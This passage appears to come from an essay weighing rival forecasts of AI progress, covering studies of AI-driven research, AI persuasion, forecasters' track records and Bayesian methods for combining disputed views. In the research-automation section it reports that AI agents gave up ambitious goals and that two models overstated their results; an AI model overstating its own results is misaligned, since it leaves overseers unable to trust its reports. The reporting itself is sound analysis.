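AI also can't explain all of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

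People read METR's result according to what they expect from the feedback loop. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics complained about the lack of rigour, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing faster than its models' abilities. In September, before METR published, Naam calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

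METR measured how much AI helps human researchers, who still run the process. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do the research itself. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

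The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers gave their papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The agents suggested promising directions but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. Those reviews found many of the same faults that the human reviewers found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

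Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, admit in AI as Normal Technology that their known position could have influenced it. They recruited colleagues who didn't all share their views, and want opponents on the core team next time. A separate test in October gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

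These results are compatible with METR's. A company can improve its models twice as fast because AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people still decide which experiments matter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

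In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was "nowhere close" to RSI. They gave no date, so nobody can mark this right or wrong. The failed papers support their view if RSI means AI that does research on its own, but METR's estimate is strong evidence against it if RSI means AI that substantially speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic may also have underestimated progress. In August it reported that its models hadn't crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research, but according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that they had.

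Anthropic has charted how much of its research work AI has automated, and the two camps now draw different predictions from the chart. Lifland and colleagues extend its lines and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause a sudden jump, because people would still have to do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify. He grants that AI might soon overcome the weaknesses his own study found, so a successful AI-written paper in 2027 would fit both views. A better test is whether progress speeds up sharply once AI can do nearly all the tasks on the chart.

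Narayanan bases his prediction on programming. A year ago, he says, many people thought that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The precedent is useful but limited, because a better app doesn't help write the next app the way a better AI might help build the next AI.

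### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor paired their prediction about forecasting, which Scott Alexander disputed, with one about persuasion. As they recall in AI as Normal Technology, they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They gave no deadline for either prediction.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested part of the second prediction. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are trained, so the study bears directly on the comparison between AI and people. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. A donation costs money, but most donors are glad to have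 given it, unlike people talked into sending their savings to a fraudster, and researchers can't ethically test that kind of persuasion.

The prediction therefore holds as worded. But Narayanan and Kapoor made it because they thought there were few real-world tasks in which AI could "blow past human performance", as it does in chess. A nearly threefold advantage over professionals looks a lot like that, so the study weakens their reason for the prediction more than the prediction itself. People who expect superintelligence can take the study as another case in which human performance was not a limit.

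For forecasting, the best comparison is FRI's ForecastBench, which regularly sets new questions for both language models and people. In October 2025 superforecasters still did better than every model, and FRI extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A tie wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. Their prediction was also about geopolitical events such as elections, while many ForecastBench questions are about economic or other data series. They think forecasting differs from chess because huge amounts of computation add little once a trained team has good data and simple software. Testing this would require comparing the best AI with such a team on many geopolitical questions. If AI won clearly and repeatedly, they would be wrong, and Alexander would have been right to doubt that people were near the limit.

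### Adoption and productivity

More than a billion people now use AI, but its effect on American productivity is still hard to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. One year's growth has many causes, so we can't tell from this figure how much AI contributed.

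Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it, since factories took decades to benefit from electricity. In the joint statement, both sides expected AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, and the *AI 2027* team predicted a sudden change only after that.

The two sides differ more about what comes later. According to Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team thinks AI will plausibly stop making mistakes like the failed flight booking within five years, and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. If by 2035 AI could be trusted with such errands everywhere, and employers preferred it to the best people in nearly every job, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about both the technology and its diffusion.

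### The forecasters' own record

In 2025, FRI checked the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached it.

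The superforecasters' predictions were further off, and most of the sceptics in FRI's later project came from this group. Worried readers can fairly trust the sceptics' dates less for this reason. It is weaker evidence against their extinction estimates, because someone can misjudge how soon AI will solve hard maths problems and still be right that killing everyone is difficult. FRI found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

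Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts it surveys repeatedly about AI's progress and effects. The results will show whether forecasters consistently err in one direction.

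## From rival views to a calibrated probability

Neither camp has a good enough record for a reader to rely on its forecasts alone. She can instead give each view some weight, work out what would follow from each, and combine the results, but this works only if she has understood both views correctly.

### How a misreading spoils a forecast

Suppose Nadia wants to know how likely it is that a large bank will let AI approve loans without human review by 2029. She gives 40% weight to a fast view of AI's future, on which the chance is 60%, and 60% weight to a slow view, on which it is 5%. Her forecast is the weighted average:

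0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 24% + 3% = 27%

If a bank does this, Nadia should trust the fast view more. She can calculate how much more with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Of the 27 percentage points, 24 came from the fast view, so its weight rises to 24/27, or 89%. If no bank does it, the fast view accounts for 16 of the other 73 points (its 40% weight times the 40% chance of this outcome under that view), so its weight falls to 22%.

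Suppose Nadia knows the slow view only from its critics. She believes its holders think nobody will ever trust AI with an important decision, so she puts the chance at 0.1% if that view is right. Or she makes the opposite mistake, softening the view until it sounds reasonable to her, and puts the chance at 40%.

| Chance on the slow view, as Nadia reads it | Her forecast | Weight on the fast view if it happens | Weight on the fast view if it doesn't |
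|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 27% | 89% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 24% | 99.8% | 21% |
| 40% | 48% | 50% | 31% |

The exaggerated reading barely changes her forecast, and if no bank hands over its loans, she may never notice the mistake. But if one does, she becomes almost certain of the fast view. Her misreading makes that event 600 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, when the correct ratio is 12.

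The softened reading has the opposite effect, leaving her undecided after an event that should have made her fairly confident. Yeomans's participants would be prone to this mistake because their imitations of their opponents were generally too mild.

Overconfidence also takes a while to correct. Suppose a bank does hand over its loans, and Nadia then makes a series of unconnected forecasts about events in places such as hospitals and courts. The fast view again gives each event a 60% chance and the slow view 5%, and none of them happens. If she has read the slow view correctly, her weight on the fast view falls below half after three failures. If she mistakenly puts the slow view's chance at 0.1% each time, it takes seven.

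The penalty shows up in the Brier score, which the philosopher David Christensen calls a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilistic forecasts (*Epistemology of Disagreement*, 2007). The score is the average, across claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it's false), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

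If Nadia's weights are sound, the fast view should be right in about eight of nine situations like hers in which the event has happened. Suppose she later learns which view was right each time. If she had said 89%, she would score 0.012 on each of the eight and 0.790 on the ninth, an average of 0.099. If she had said 99.8%, she would score almost zero on the eight and 0.995 on the ninth, an average of 0.111, which is about 12% worse. But the misreading, 99.8%, would get the better score in eight of the nine situations, so a short run of results could easily convince her that her certainty was justified.

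A 12% difference looks small because a single Brier score can't exceed 1, but betting losses have no such limit. Someone who is 99.8% sure would risk $390 to win $1. At Nadia's true odds of 8 to 1, that bet loses about $42 on average.

The arithmetic treats the slow view's 5% as known, but such a figure rarely is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't attach probabilities to most of their claims, so a reader who wants a number for their view has to infer one from their writing and should record it as her own guess.

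### The readers whom GPT-5 convinced

Something like Nadia's mistake happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Max Read, in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, called Narayanan and Kapoor's argument "increasingly confirmed by events". He gave GPT-5 as an example, because many people had expected a leap and got "a pretty normal upgrade". He also quoted a Reddit user who had become much less worried about superintelligence. Dave Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, borrowed Read's title to describe the public reaction and compared the new model to the latest iPhone.

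Narayanan and Kapoor didn't welcome this support, since they expect AI's effects to come slowly whatever happens to capabilities. In AI as Normal Technology, they asked how good people's evidence could be if one product update changed their minds about where AI was going.

The readers seem to have confused the thesis with the claim that AI progress is stalling. Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* took up that claim after the release of GPT-5, which was relevant to it. The table uses invented weights and chances to show how the evidence might affect three views. Under the normal-technology view, a disappointing release has a 50% chance because the view fits either result.

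| View | Weight before | Chance of a disappointing GPT-5 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is coming soon | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| AI is normal technology | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Progress is stalling | 20% | 80% | 35% |

Most of the weight the first view loses goes to stalling. A reader who groups the last two views as "normal technology" would see their combined weight rise from 60% to 78% and credit Narayanan and Kapoor's view with the whole increase.

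Their view does become slightly more probable in the table, because a rival view became less probable. If the reader had started with only the first two views, at 50% each, theirs would have risen to 67%. So they overstate slightly in saying that disappointment with a release shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view. But the gain would disappear if the rival view's holders had expected the same release.

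It's also doubtful that GPT-5 showed a slowdown. *GPT-5*, in thezvi's newsletter, quoted the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who thought OpenAI's models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Oman Observer's *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025) pointed to OpenAI's relentless pace of releases. GPT-5 looks less impressive compared with a model released a few months earlier than compared with GPT-4.

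Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation was that OpenAI had concentrated on making GPT-5 easier to use, and that its automatic switching between models had greatly increased the use of "thinking" models. They think the spread of AI depends on this kind of work, so they counted GPT-5 as a success.

Read's essay is better than this one inference. Most of it argues that chatbot companies make people dependent on their products, as social media companies did, and that argument doesn't depend on GPT-5 being weak. But anyone who adopted the normal-technology view because of a dull release would have just as much reason to drop it after an impressive one, and both changes of mind would rest on the same misreading.

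### How far to move towards people who disagree

Suppose Nadia now understands the slow view, but its arguments still don't persuade her. Informed people believe it, and philosophers disagree about how much that should affect her own view.

Conciliationists think that learning that others disagree should often change your confidence a lot. Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other says $45. Because the friends have been right equally often in the past, Christensen thinks each should now find the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, he thinks that if two weather forecasters with equal records and the same data put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

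Christensen's reason is that, before doing the sum, both friends would have agreed that each was equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. Each also knew that her own reasoning would seem convincing to her, so the fact that it does is no evidence that the other person slipped. He concludes that people should judge who made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga defends the "equal weight view", on which people should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as their own. A peer, for Elga, is someone they would expect, before thinking the question through, to be as likely to be right as they are if the two disagreed. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, she could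 eventually become almost certain that she was the better judge just by counting disagreements, which Elga finds absurd.

Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, replies that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same facts, and one arrives at 80% and the other at 20%. The equal weight view requires both to move to 50%, even if the facts clearly support the second peer's 20%. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference at 80%, although both badly misjudged the evidence.

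Kelly's view that it can be reasonable to stand firm is often called steadfast, but he doesn't recommend ignoring peers. He describes a mathematician who correctly proves a conjecture, but every colleague she asks thinks the proof is unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less certain, even though she is right. On his "total evidence view", the facts and the opinions both count, and which counts for more depends on how much there is of each.

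Brian Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that philosophers who hold the equal weight view have some peers who reject it, so by their own view they should be less confident in it.

Kelly's position suits the AI debate better, because the amount of direct evidence varies so much between questions. When a computer has checked a proof line by line, a doubtful mathematician's opinion adds very little. The evidence about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 is mostly argument, so other informed people's conclusions should count for more.

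All of this depends on who counts as a peer. *Disagreement* (2012), whose full title ends "A Good Peer is Hard to Find", outlines the sceptical argument that worries philosophers. If it's irrational to keep a belief once an acknowledged peer rejects it, and peers disagree about nearly everything interesting, then people should give up most of their interesting beliefs.

Elga avoids this conclusion with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Ann also can't set aside the whole group of questions and judge Beth afresh, because she would have too little of her moral outlook left to judge with.

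Worried and sceptical forecasters disagree about how training works, what test results mean and where the burden of proof lies, so each group can find reasons to discount the other. Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them on related questions. FRI similarly found that each group expected to learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Relying on like-minded people is comfortable for both groups, but it could keep either of them wrong for a long time.

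Forecasts whose outcomes are already known provide some independent evidence. A reader can use them to discount the superforecasters' dates without first deciding whether superintelligence is near, but they help little in judging the risk of extinction.

Misreading a view can also lead a reader to give it too little weight. In a variant of Christensen's restaurant example, the friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. It's reasonable to ignore her, because anyone who had made the obvious check would have rejected that answer. But suppose she said $45 and her companion misheard. He would dismiss a reliable judge because of something she never said. A reader who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to fizzle out, or that MIRI fears malicious robots, may likewise dismiss them for views they don't hold.

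### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

People can "split the difference" between two forecasts by averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds. Both methods give the same answer in most of the philosophers' examples. The midpoint between 55% and 45% is 50% either way, as is the midpoint between 80% and 20%. The choice of method matters much more for the medians of 20% and 0.12% that FRI's worried and sceptical forecasters gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

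The average of the two probabilities is about 10%. Averaging the log-odds instead means taking the geometric mean of the odds, as FRI did with estimates of a crux. Here the geometric mean is the square root of 0.25 × 0.0012, or about 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The simple average is about six times that.

The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for 10%. If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, a forecaster should average their probabilities, which is how Nadia got her 27%. Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

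A single extreme forecaster can also dominate an average of log-odds. One of FRI's sceptics started at 0.000001%. If his figure replaced the sceptics' median of 0.12%, the average of log-odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.005%, while the average of probabilities would stay at 10%. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on his evidence. If he has excellent evidence for his lower figure, averaging probabilities effectively discards it.

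Commenters on the post gave an example where averaging probabilities misleads. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly persuade people to buy a lot of tickets. Another commenter simulated experts who had watched the same evidence build up for different lengths of time. Those who had watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts and deserved more weight, so averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities. Commenters reported that averaging log-odds had also done better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

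*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives one explanation, which is that random errors push an average of probabilities towards 50%. This happens because a forecast that should be 2% can be far too high but at most two points too low. Random errors arguably don't have this effect on an average of log-odds.

The choice therefore depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they are making noisy estimates from the same model of the world, averaging log-odds is probably better. FRI's two groups seem to disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions, so their disagreement is more like uncertainty about which model is right. That favours averaging probabilities, as does using the result to decide how much to spend on prevention.

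Even then, 10% is the answer only for someone who finds the two groups equally credible. FRI recruited eleven people from each side because they disagreed, so the equal numbers don't show how much weight each side deserves. A reader who gives the worried group 25% of the weight and the sceptics 75% gets about 5%.

### Objections to weighing rival views

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that people who mix their worldview with *AI 2027*'s may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Suppose someone accepts from *AI 2027* that AI will far surpass humans within a few years, and from Narayanan and Kapoor that controlling AI without aligning it isn't especially hard. She concludes that superintelligence is both near and safe. Neither side's reasons support her conclusion, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject such rapid progress and the *AI 2027* team expects controls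 other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

Nadia avoids this by working out each probability inside a complete view and combining only the results. She thinks banks will probably hand over their loans if the fast view is right and almost certainly won't if the slow view is, so her 27% doesn't describe a future halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a good reason to weigh their view as a whole.

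Some views, though, contain parts that a reader can accept separately. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so a reader can consistently accept the first and doubt the second. She should then treat that combination as a third view and give it its own probability. It's also wise to reserve some probability for every view on the list being wrong. Otherwise, evidence that fits none of them well will make the one that fits it least badly look strong.

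Giving every view a hearing need not create false balance, which people worry about when, for example, a broadcaster gives a crank and a scientist equal time. Elga says everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but how far to move just because someone disagrees is a separate question. A reader can restate a view perfectly and still give it 1% weight. If the event has a 60% chance on that view, the view adds only 0.6 percentage points to her forecast.

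That answer works for a private forecast, but in public writing, readers who see two summaries of equal length will assume that the views are about equally credible. A writer who thinks otherwise should say how much weight she gives each view and why. She can't set those weights just by counting supporters, because a hundred people who learned their view from the same essay haven't reached it independently.

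The last objection is that someone good at building cases can make any view look credible, including a terrible one. This is true, and they can persuade themselves as well as their audience. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, the people who argued against their own side changed their opinions, although nobody had checked which side was right.

Readers can guard against this by using Bayes' rule and asking how likely such a good case would be if the view were false. Suppose a brilliant advocate can write a persuasive case for 90% of true views and 80% of false ones. A persuasive case from her should then raise a reader's probability for a view from 10% to only about 11%. Language models have made persuasive cases easy to produce, so a fluent argument alone should now change that probability even less. A fact that readers can check, or an error that the argument exposes in their own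 reasoning, can still change it a lot.

The objection applies more to steelmanning than to faithful restatement. Someone steelmanning a view leaves out the bad reasons for it, which a restatement would include, so the audience can't tell how much the view had to be improved. Considering the opposite reduced bias in experiments, and it also helps here if people do it in both directions, spending as long on the best case against a view as on the best case for it before they change their forecasts.
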